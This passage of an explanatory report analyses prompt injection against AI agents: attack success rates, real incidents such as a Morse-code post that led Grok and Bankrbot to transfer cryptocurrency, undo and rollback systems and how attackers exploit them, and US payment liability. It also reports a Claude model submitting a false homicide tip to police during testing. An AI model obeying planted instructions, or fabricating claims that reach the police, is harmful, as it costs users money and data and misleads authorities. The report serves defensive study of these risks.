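Adaptive attackers see how the model responded and revise the attack. The two coding tests of Fable 5.1 show how much the attacker's skill matters. Both tests used the same 40 scenarios, but the success rate was 9 percent for the first attacker and 57 percent for the second, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

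Anthropic considers this kind of test harsher than real life. The attacker practices on the same scenarios the test uses and gets 200 attempts at each. A criminal usually does not know how the victim has set up the agent, and each failed attempt could alert someone. This is a fair objection, but criminals can subscribe to a commercial agent and practice on their own copy without alerting the victim. They would still have to guess the victim's files, settings and instructions.

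The value of *h* in the conversion formula should therefore match the attack the agent is likely to face. If a criminal sends the same agent 100 different emails, the success rate for a single attempt is too low. If the agent reads one crude attack on a web page, the rate for 200 attempts by a trained attacker is far too high.

### What is known about real attacks?

People plant instructions for AI systems outside tests too. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to review them favorably. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's data without anyone clicking on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

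These cases show that attacks are possible and that some people try them, but they are not enough to calculate *e*, the number of attacks agents encounter divided by the number of tasks they perform. The share of web pages containing malicious instructions would not be enough either, because agents do not visit pages at random. An agent looking for a suspiciously cheap phone probably sees more dangerous pages than one checking the weather. An agent that reads email is easier to target because the attacker can send it a message.

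Developers could estimate exposure from what their own safeguards flag, but they would have to allow for false alarms. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack, and a probe catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean tasks. In a million tasks, it would flag 90 attacks and about 1,000 clean tasks. Counting every flag as an attack would make exposure look about 11 times as high as it is.

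The result depends heavily on exposure, which is uncertain. The next table keeps the $50 task and the $500 loss with no recovery, and uses three of the success rates measured for Fable 5.1. The first is its single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark.

| Success rate | Loss rate if 1 task in 10,000 meets an attack | Loss rate if 1 task in 100 meets an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one attempt, fixed attacks) | 0.01 basis points | 1 basis point |
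| 12.80% (stronger coding attacker, with probes) | 1.3 basis points | 128 basis points |
| 56.87% (stronger coding attacker, no probes) | 5.7 basis points | 569 basis points |

Nobody has good public figures for *L* or *u* either. The loss depends on what the agent can access, and the share recovered depends on which of its actions someone can undo. A cardholder can dispute a payment, but a user whose agent has forwarded a private file may never notice and has no refund to claim.

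Multiplying the overall success rate by the average potential loss across all attempted attacks can also mislead. Anthropic found that all the attacks that succeeded in its browsing test were in low-severity scenarios. If mainly low-harm attacks succeed, the calculation would overstate the expected loss. It could understate the loss if criminals used their best attacks on the most valuable targets.

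Exposure could also change quickly. Criminals have little reason to plant instructions for agents that few people use or that cannot spend money, so *e* could be low today and rise once millions of agents have access to bank accounts.

### Is prompt injection like fraud?

OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which society has never eliminated. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, the company acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved. On this view, a small success rate does not make agents unusable, just as companies still use email despite forged invoices. A human bookkeeper can also pay the wrong account, so the fair comparison is between an agent and a person doing the same job. Developers can keep finding new attacks and training models to resist them, and the drop from 3.77 to 0.21 percent in OpenAI's tests suggests that this works,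 at least against the kinds of attack they test.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more weight on limiting the damage. It has warned that developers may never fully fix prompt injection within the model, and *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) repeats the warning. The NCSC argues that a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. In an older attack called SQL injection, a criminal types database commands into a form, such as the box for a customer's name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, however, receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of words, and has to infer which words are instructions to follow.

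The NCSC therefore advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the agent can do when that happens. OpenAI's training lowers *h* in the formula, and the NCSC's advice mainly lowers *L*. If the grocery agent could spend no more than $60, the loss rate with common, strong attacks would fall from 500 to 60 basis points, even if the model were just as easy to fool. A spending limit would not stop the agent from leaking email, so the user would also need to restrict which files and accounts it can open.

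Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection," argues that even a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks does not provide security, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The coding tests support this view. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker failed in 87 percent of its attempts but succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. According to VentureBeat, Willison also objects to making ordinary users responsible for noticing when an agent has been hijacked.

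Card thieves are persistent too, and banks accept that some will succeed. But a failed attempt may lose the thief a stolen card number that cost money to buy, while sending another malicious email costs almost nothing. A thief who succeeds gets at most the card's available balance or credit, and the issuer can then cancel the number. The damage from a hijacked agent with access to a company's email and files has no such built-in limit, and an attack that works on one agent may work on many others.

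Much of the disagreement is therefore about *L*. For a shopping agent with a $60 limit, OpenAI's comparison with fraud is reasonable, and a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks would prevent most losses. For an agent that could send out a hospital's patient records, Willison's objection is much stronger, because one success in 100 attempts could be a disaster. The NCSC's advice is useful in both cases because it does not depend on knowing how often attacks occur or how many the model will resist.

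## Which actions of a hijacked agent can be undone?

The unrecovered share of a loss, *u*, depends on what the hijacked agent did. If the agent changed a number in a spreadsheet, the user may be able to restore the old number. If it emailed a customer list to a stranger, the user can't undo the disclosure, because the stranger can keep a copy.

Recovery can mean restoration, which returns things to their earlier state, or compensation, which makes up for a change that remains. Reallocation only moves the loss to someone else, as most chargebacks do.

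### What the user can recover

Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent that has access to its user's email, saved files and payment card.

| What the agent does | What the user can recover |
|---|---|
| Reads a saved file | Nothing has changed, so there is nothing to undo |
| Edits a saved file | The old version, if the system kept one |
| Buys a refundable train ticket | The price, less any cancellation fee |
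| Deletes the only copy of a folder of photographs | Nothing |
| Emails a customer the wrong delivery date | Not the email, but the user can send a correction |
| Emails a stranger a confidential contract | Nothing |

Researchers disagree about how to classify sent messages. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the message.

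Each view is right for some emails. A correction fixes the wrong delivery date if the customer reads it in time, but it does not undo the contract. An attacker may choose what a hijacked agent writes, so it is safer to put its emails in the stricter class.

Zhai and colleagues also point out that a more capable model cannot unsend a delivered email. How hard an action is to undo depends on the tools, so developers can make undoing easier only by changing the tools or by postponing the irreversible steps.

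### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action.
- The agent's principal, meaning the person or account whose authority it uses, can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

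Suppose a hijacked agent changes the price of a shop's $200 headphones to $2 in its online catalog, and an employee notices half an hour later. A log that shows the old price may meet the first condition, but the employee also needs permission to edit the catalog. If the employee has it and no customer has seen the $2 price, restoring the old price fully undoes the change. If a customer has already ordered 40 pairs, the shop would also have to compensate for the change by canceling the order and perhaps offering the customer a voucher.

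An attacker can also try to break these conditions, for example by telling the agent to delete the old versions of the file before editing it. Backups therefore help only if the agent cannot delete them.

### How many tools are irreversible?

Many agents reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a draft registry of 536 tools on 20 of these servers and sorted them into five classes.

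| Class | Meaning | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reads or previews without changing anything | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | Meets the three conditions | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | 7.3% |
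| R4, irreversible | Discloses information, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that can do more, 56.7 percent are classed as irreversible, partly because the registry rates each tool by its broadest effect. For example, a tool that can run any change to a database counts as irreversible, even though many of those changes would be easy to reverse.

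The labels are also uncertain, because Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance and nobody has checked them independently. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated all but two, which lacked evidence. For 139 of these ratings, Sufi approved an AI's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong, because it put a browser search tool in the no-effect class even though the tool has an option to write its results to a file.

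Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft registry, while 67 were in a higher class and six in a lower one. The ratings matched for 28 of 34 no-effect tools and 30 of 34 irreversible tools, but for only one of the 31 restorable tools. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count people who might see a notification of the change and who would carry out the recovery.

If the whole registry followed the same pattern as the sample, about 31 percent of the tools would be irreversible, rather than 21.5 percent. The estimate is rough because one person mostly approved an AI's suggestions, which is weak evidence that the higher ratings are right. But it suggests that restorable tools are rarer than the registry indicates.

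Tool developers can also publish hints about their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the classes differed from those in the registry. Ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry had read-only hints. Either label could be wrong, but an agent that trusted the hints might use those tools without asking anyone.

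### Undoing an edit can erase a colleague's work

Suppose an agent changes the first paragraph of a shared report at 10:00, a colleague rewrites the third paragraph at 10:20, and the user discovers the agent's change at 11:00. Restoring the copy from before 10:00 would remove both edits.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with three recovery methods. The first restored the saved copy regardless of later changes. The second restored it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the original, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's change.

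| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work disappears | No change, for a person to resolve | Agent's edit disappears, colleague's stays |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work disappears | No change, for a person to resolve | No change, for a person to resolve |

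The results were the same for all four test files. If the system could not save a copy first, it treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it.

Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in Git, which many programmers use to keep versions of their code. The usual undo command removed the agent's commit, or saved set of changes, when it was the latest one. When a colleague had made a later commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk.

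In the experiment, undoing a Git commit made while merging two versions restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. The draft registry had labelled the commit tool restorable, so this case is an exception.

In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and a colleague then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the colleague's row. The database looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the start and the end would have passed.

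The database committed a change to an existing value as soon as the tool finished, so SQLite's rollback command could not undo it. If the system had saved the old value, it could restore it, or leave the current value in place if a colleague had changed it since.

Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

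Waghmare and Sufi's experiments used a few invented files and drafts, chosen to test particular claims about recovery. The experiments show that an undo command can fail or destroy later work, but not how often this happens in real offices. They also left out edits made at the same time as the recovery.

### Reading can also leak data

Reading a web page is in the no-effect class, but it can leak information. If an attacker gets the agent to open a web address that contains a customer's name, whoever runs the site receives the name.

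Waghmare and Sufi therefore tested a rule based on what the agent has already read. Once the agent has read any data, the rule treats any later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded test runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often the agent would have needed to ask a person for approval.

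Attacks succeeded in 47 of the runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of these. Their rule would have required approval for all 29 actions. A simpler rule, which required approval for everything except reading, would have caught 18 of them. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the simpler rule produced 1,895 approval requests, and Waghmare and Sufi's rule added only nine more.

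All 11 extra catches were in workplace chat tasks, and all depended on treating web pages as a possible leak. This is a good reason not to assume that tools that read are safe, but it doesn't prove that the rule would prevent attacks. Nobody knows whether users would have refused the requests, and the count leaves out 18 successful attacks.

### A hijacker chooses the action

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined what agents did with their tools, rather than what the tools could do. It analyzed 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that outside customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

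This is consistent with the 21.5 percent in the registry because the registry counts each tool once, while an agent may read files hundreds of times and send one email. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where much of the work is reading and editing files.

The 0.8 percent is also a share of actions, so it doesn't show how many tasks include an irreversible action. If every task took 125 actions and one of them was sending an email, 0.8 percent of actions would be irreversible, but every task would include one.

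Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each action without the context of the full session and couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, when agents had less access to people's email and money than they do now.

Even if the 0.8 percent figure is exactly right, we can learn little about hijackings from it. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, eight of which are emails to customers. A random mistake would affect an email less than 1 percent of the time. But a hijacker can make the agent's next action an email with the customer list attached. The risk from a hijacking therefore depends on whether the agent can send the email at all, however rarely it normally sends one.

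Attackers usually want something they can keep, such as data or money, so they have little use for a refundable train ticket in the victim's name. Losses of data or money are often the hardest to reverse, even if the attacker does not want to cause permanent damage.

Human approval could stop some of these actions. Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of tool calls had a human involved in some way, but Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Even when a person was involved in the task, they may not have read a particular email before the agent sent it.

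### A leaked password and a leaked medical record

The owner of a leaked password can't undo the leak but can change the password, so that the attacker's copy stops working, much as a stolen card number does when the issuer cancels it. The owner needs to do this quickly, because an attacker who logs in before the change can copy files, and a new password does not undo that.

Patients can't replace their medical histories. If an agent sends a psychiatric diagnosis to a patient's employer, the hospital can apologize and pay damages, but the employer still knows. A criminal who keeps a copy could also use the diagnosis for blackmail years later. Some other secrets lose value over time. A company's confidential bid, for example, is worth much less to a rival once the contract is awarded.

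Some agents may already handle medical information. One group of actions in Anthropic's sample involved retrieving patients' records for people who asked for them, although Anthropic could not tell whether the records were real. Retrieving a record changes nothing by itself, but if the agent gives it to the wrong person, no later action can restore the patient's privacy.

### The Grok cryptocurrency transfer

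Part of a payment can be returned even if the payment is irreversible in principle. On May 4, 2026, an attacker used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to take cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to it. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000.

According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it in a public reply. The translation was an instruction to Bankrbot, an agent that can move cryptocurrency in response to posts. Bankrbot reportedly treated Grok's reply as a command and sent the tokens. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored replies from Grok to prevent this, but its developers left out that safeguard when they rewrote the software.

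The recipient soon sold the tokens, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Bankr's developer later said 80 percent of the funds had come back. If the tokens were worth $200,000, about $40,000 was still missing. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that a group representing the token's holders said the attacker offered to return the money only after they had obtained his personal details.

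That is much more than the 16 percent that British banks recovered on reimbursable scam claims, even though the banks had a formal way to request the money. But the recovery depended on finding and pressuring the attacker. A victim whose attacker stayed anonymous might have recovered nothing, so assuming that *u* is 20 percent for cryptocurrency theft would be unwise.

### The false police tip

The other incident involved no attacker. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, as described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

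The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe the killer.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28 and told the police on October 7. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and 81 to report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

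The tip had little impact because it had been marked as spam and never reached investigators, not because anyone undid it. If a detective had read it, Anthropic could have withdrawn the claim only after discovering that the model had made it, and by then the police might have questioned an innocent person.

An 81-day delay would still leave time for a card chargeback, which an issuer can usually start within 120 days. Cardholders also get regular statements, where they can notice a false payment. An agent's user might have to search the agent's logs to find a false message, as Anthropic did.

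## How well do systems for undoing agent actions work?

Current systems can often undo an agent's mistakes in files and servers that the systems control. They are much worse at undoing payments and messages. Few tests have included an attacker. Most systems combine some of four methods: restoring a saved copy, taking a further step to reverse each earlier one, holding actions until someone has checked them, and delaying actions so that the user can cancel.

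### One trip, four methods

Suppose a user in San Francisco asks an agent to book a trip to Berlin and Cologne. The agent writes an itinerary file, buys a $900 flight and looks for a hotel. One hotel's page contains planted instructions that lead the agent to pay $500 for a nonrefundable room that doesn't exist and email the "hotel" a scan of the user's passport. The agent then buys a $60 train ticket. The user discovers the fraud the next morning.

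A snapshot system saves a copy of the agent's files, and sometimes its memory and running programs, before risky steps. After a mistake, the user chooses a copy and the system restores it. This recovers the itinerary, but not the $500 or the passport scan. Restoring a copy from before the flight purchase can also cause a new problem, because the agent then has no record of the ticket and may buy another one.

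The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga in 1987. It pairs each step with a compensating step, such as cancelling a booking. If a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For this trip, it would cancel the train, the room and then the flight. The user would get back $60 for the train, nothing for the room, and $750 for the flight after a $150 fee. The user would be $650 worse off with no trip, and the attacker would still have the passport scan.

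In this case the saga would not undo the booking automatically, because the fake hotel confirmed it and so no step failed. Someone would have to notice the fraud before anything was cancelled.

With staging, the agent prepares the bookings and the email, but the system holds them until a person or program has checked them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that work with data, where the system commits only the effects it has validated. Staging could protect both the $500 and the passport scan. But the reviewer might approve the booking, since the hotel's page looks real and hotels do ask for passports. The fare may also rise while the agent waits.

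With delay, each action takes effect after a set time, say an hour, unless the user cancels it. The user does not have to approve every step, but doing nothing counts as consent, so the payment and the email both go out if the user is asleep.

| Method | Itinerary file | $500 for the fake room | Passport scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Restored | Lost | Disclosed |
| Saga | Restored, if the system saved the old text | Lost, because the "hotel" refuses a refund | Disclosed |
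| Staging | Unchanged until approval | Safe if the reviewer rejects the booking | Safe if the reviewer rejects the email |
| Delay | Unchanged for an hour | Safe if the user cancels in time | Safe if the user cancels in time |

### What the research systems achieved

In *GoEX*, an early proposal for undoing agent actions, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. An agent could therefore act first and let the user undo the result. GoEX can have a language model write a reverse command or hold a database change open until the user commits it. The reverse command is less reliable, so GoEX first tries it on a small test copy.

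For actions that nobody can undo, Patil and colleagues proposed damage confinement, which limits what the agent can reach. GoEX gives the agent login credentials only for the services that the user's request mentions. If the user asked for a Slack message, a planted instruction to empty the user's bank account would fail. Confinement would not protect the passport scan if the user had asked the agent to email hotels, because the agent would then have the email credentials. The paper reports no experiments.

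*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. The system keeps a permanent log of completed actions and a graph of which steps depend on which, so that it can cancel only the affected bookings. Chang and Geng explain the design with a trip to Berlin and Cologne but tested it on four scheduling problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding. When a traffic jam disrupted the wedding plan, the model DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A permanent log should prevent this kind of error. However, Chang and Geng give no success rates, and their tests did not cancel any real bookings.

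*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that undo helps. It describes a team of agents, also called STRATUS, that repairs failures in cloud computing systems. The team makes up to 20 changes in one attempt, then scores the system's condition from its alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. If the score is worse than before, a separate undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. STRATUS refuses actions it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

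On 13 simulated failures, STRATUS fixed nine and the best competing agent fixed six. A version of STRATUS that retried without undoing its failed attempts fixed only three, and a version that never retried fixed two. Retrying therefore helped little unless the agent could also undo those attempts, although 13 problems is a small sample. On a second benchmark, STRATUS fixed 50.0 percent of failures, compared with 9.2 percent for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight of the 18 problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting components whose simulated faults then disappeared, and Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work on real faults.

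*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent irreversible actions. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches a hand-written list of tools for a way to undo the change. It scores the undo path from 0 to 1, based on the weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. This check has a big advantage against hijacking because it does not depend on anyone noticing the attack.

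The tests used simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. On the airline tasks, POLAR raised the average reward, a measure of task success, by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of six models. Overall, it helped in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On the shop tasks, one model's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers wanted.

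It is also unclear whether the search for an undo path helped. A version that blocked nearly every change on the airline tasks gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080 in the same tests. The reward does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and the tests never ran the undo paths to see if they worked.

| System | Test | Compared with | Result | Attacker in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
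| GoEX | None | – | – | – |
| SagaLLM | Four scheduling problems | Four models working alone | Individual cases, no success rates | No |
| STRATUS | 13 cloud failures | Best competing agent | Fixed 69.2%, against 46.2% | No |
| STRATUS | 18 cloud failures | Benchmark's own agent | Fixed 50.0%, against 9.2% | No |
| POLAR | Customer service tasks, six models | Same model without POLAR | Better in 8 of 18 combinations | No |

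### Restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Attackers can also exploit the undo system. In an example from *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent sends $500 to Bob and then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a snapshot from just before the payment, and the agent pays Bob again.

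Banks can catch accidental repeat payments by checking whether two requests have the same reference number. Ordinary software sends the same number when it retries, but a language model may write a new one, so the bank treats the retry as a new payment. In tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten trials that included a restore and in none of the ten that didn't.

The same trick can work on permissions. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. An employee could restore the agent to the moment before it used the approval and tell it to delete another customer's data. This succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

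ACRFence is a proposed defense that would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model would compare each new action with the record. If the agent tried to repeat the payment to Bob, ACRFence would return the earlier result without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the payment until the agent explicitly marked it as a new course of action. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but have not built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often its model would misclassify an action or how often an attacker could manipulate it.

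A simpler partial fix would be to have ordinary code derive the reference number from the invoice, so that a second attempt has the same number as the first. Changing the order in which the agent pays the bill and records the payment would not be enough. A crash between the two steps can lead to a second payment if the agent pays first, or leave the bill unpaid if it records the payment first.

### Undo features in current products

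*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and describes rollback as the rarest capability. It distinguishes an agent's memory from its workflow records, such as a list of open tasks, and from its effects on the outside world. To recover from the fake hotel booking, the agent has to repair all three by forgetting the planted instruction, marking the hotel as not yet booked, and getting the $500 back.

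Most products restore only some of this. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 347 tasks on each of five products and restored a randomly chosen snapshot in each run. They then checked whether the snapshot had missed relevant parts of the agent's state, and whether the restored parts dated from different moments. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Product | What it restores | Runs with missing state | Runs with mismatched parts |
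|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages and workflow progress | 86% | 0% |
| CrewAI | Task progress, results and memory | 95% | 0% |
| Hermes | Project files and the last turn of conversation | 73% | 69% |
| Cline | Project files, task history, or both | 82% | 72% |
| E2B | The whole virtual computer, including running programs | 0% | 0% |

Wu and colleagues counted a problem as relevant if it could change the outcome of the task, so these figures are not rates of actual harm. They also caution against using the results to rank the products' security, because the products take snapshots at different times. But when they chose 30 of the failures and designed an attack to exploit each one, every attack succeeded.

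In one attack on Hermes, the agent removed malware from a project and recorded that the project had passed a scan. Restoring the older files brought back the malware, but the agent still had the record of the clean scan. In an attack on Cline, the agent set up email forwarding on a test mailbox and then switched to a real one. After a restore, the agent repeated the setup, but the mail service was still connected to the real mailbox, so it began forwarding that mailbox's messages.

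E2B avoided both problems in the table because it saves everything inside the virtual computer together. It can't restore anything outside that computer, such as a bank balance. In 2.3 percent of runs, the agent left an outside effect that it had no record of after being restored. The rate would probably be higher for a shopping agent, since few of the test tasks used outside services.

User reports suggest that similar faults occur in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues list complaints about 12 products, for example that CrewAI sent emails twice and that an undo in the coding tool Cursor reversed the work of unrelated agents. Google warns in the documentation for its agent software that rewinding a session does not undo effects on outside systems.

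### Why a hijacking is harder to undo than a mistake

An honest mistake often prompts a repair because it crashes a program or makes a booking fail, but a successful hijacking may not cause any errors. If an attacker made a STRATUS agent copy a customer database to another server, the alerts and capacity would probably look normal, and the system would keep the change.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which a language model reviews the agent's progress when the agent requests it and at automatically scheduled points. If the reviewer finds a problem, the system restores an earlier snapshot but keeps notes on what went wrong. This raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points in tests with honest errors. However, a hijacked agent might never request a review, and the reviewer reads the agent's history, which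 may include the attacker's text. The notes could also carry the planted instruction into the next attempt, but without them the agent might return to the same web page and be hijacked again.

Like any backup, the log and the undo tool also have to be out of the hijacked agent's reach. Hermes and Cline keep their snapshots in a Git store separate from the project's own history, but an agent that can run commands on the same computer may still have permission to change that store. Running the log and the undo tool under an account that the agent can't use is safer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a record that reveals any tampering. This would help investigators work out what happened, but the undo tool couldn't use a damaged log to restore files.

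Later legitimate work may also depend on the bad change, and this problem can extend well beyond the shared files in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments. For example, if the fake hotel's address goes into the itinerary, the agent might book a taxi to it and a colleague might reserve a restaurant nearby. Canceling the room would leave both bookings in place.

*SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a system that logs each action and keeps a graph of which steps depend on which. When a step fails, it can find the later steps that relied on it and reverse or replan them. This would work for the taxi booking if the agent had made it through the same system, but it would miss the restaurant reservation, which the colleague made by phone after reading the itinerary. STRATUS avoids conflicting changes by letting only one agent make changes at a time, which is practical for a short repair but not for an office where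 people share files all day.

### Is there enough time to undo the damage?

An action can be undone only if someone notices it and responds before the undo window closes. There seem to be no good public figures on how long users take to notice a hijacked agent. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, but that case involved no attacker.

The effect of checking more often is easier to estimate. Suppose someone reviews the agent's log at fixed intervals, always recognizes a hijacking and responds immediately. If the attack comes at a random time, the chance of catching it within the undo window is the length of that window divided by the time between reviews, up to 100 percent.

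| Undo window | Daily review | Weekly review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 1 hour | 4% | 0.6% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 7% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 14% |
| 120 days | 100% | 100% |

The 120 days in the last row is the usual time limit for a card dispute, so even a weekly review would leave plenty of time to contest a payment. A 30-second option to unsend an email is almost useless against a hijacking unless an automatic check spots the problem, because hardly anyone reads an agent's log that quickly. Once a passport scan has reached the attacker, sending it can't be undone.

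Snapshots can expire too. Hermes keeps at most 20 per project by default and leaves out files larger than 10 MB. If an agent changed a project's files every five minutes, the oldest snapshot would be less than two hours old. A user who checked the next morning would find only copies made after the attack. Cline and LangGraph set no default limit, so they are more likely to have a clean copy, but the user still has to work out which copies are clean.

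Longer delays give users more time to catch attacks but slow down legitimate work. A 12-hour delay on every booking would let a user who reviews actions once a day catch half of the attacks, but the agent might lose the cheap fare it was trying to buy. Developers could delay only the riskiest actions, such as payments to new recipients and emails with attachments. They could also pause the delay while the user is away, so that an action an attacker triggers at two in the morning doesn't go through an hour later, before the user has seen it.

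## Who pays when a hijacked agent makes a purchase?

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy running shoes for up to $500 and gives it a card to pay with. An attacker has planted an instruction in one of the pages the agent reads, and the agent follows it, buying $400 of digital gift cards and sending the attacker the codes. The attacker spends them within the hour. A week later, the user sees the payment and calls the bank.

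If a thief had stolen the card number, a US cardholder would normally owe nothing. When a hijacked agent makes the purchase, the bank can reply that the customer gave the agent the card. Who loses the $400 depends largely on whether giving the agent the card counts as authorizing the payment.

### If the user paid by debit card

Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. But if the consumer gave that person the card or login, that person's transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank otherwise, even if they break the consumer's instructions. Someone who lends a nephew a debit card for $50 of groceries is liable if he buys $400 of gift cards.

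*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, applies the same rule to AI agents and calls this part of the law largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade body for retail banks, concludes only that consumers may be liable.

Unlike the nephew, an AI agent may not be a person under Regulation E, which defines a person as a human being or an organization. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) also points out that US law cannot hold an agent itself responsible. Someone else must therefore have made the transfer, and there are three candidates.

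| Who made the transfer? | Argument | What the user owes |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The agent is a tool, like a web browser | $400 |
| The company that runs the agent | It is an organization, and the user gave it the card | $400 |
| The attacker | The agent was the attacker's tool, and the user never gave the attacker the card | $0, if the user reports it in time |

The first two answers both favor the bank, so the bank does not need to argue that software is a person. The third answer is the user's best argument, but it works only if the agent was hijacked, because there would be no attacker to blame if the agent had bought gift cards through its own mistake.

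Lande (2026) warns banks in *New Reg E Liability* that they could end up paying for agents' errors. He asks whether a customer whose agent orders 260 chicken nuggets could call the order unauthorized. One obstacle is the requirement that the customer received no benefit. A customer who receives the nuggets has benefited, unlike the victim of the gift card attack.

Lande also asks whether the consumer was fraudulently induced to hand over the card details. But the gift card attacker never had those details; the attacker only tricked the agent into using them. A bank could compare this with APP fraud, which Regulation E generally does not cover, and argue that deceiving the agent is the same as deceiving its user.

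The bank probably has the better argument under the current wording, because the user gave the card to the agent's provider. But the user never saw the lie and had no chance to doubt it, so they are not much like an ordinary scam victim.

### If the user paid by credit card

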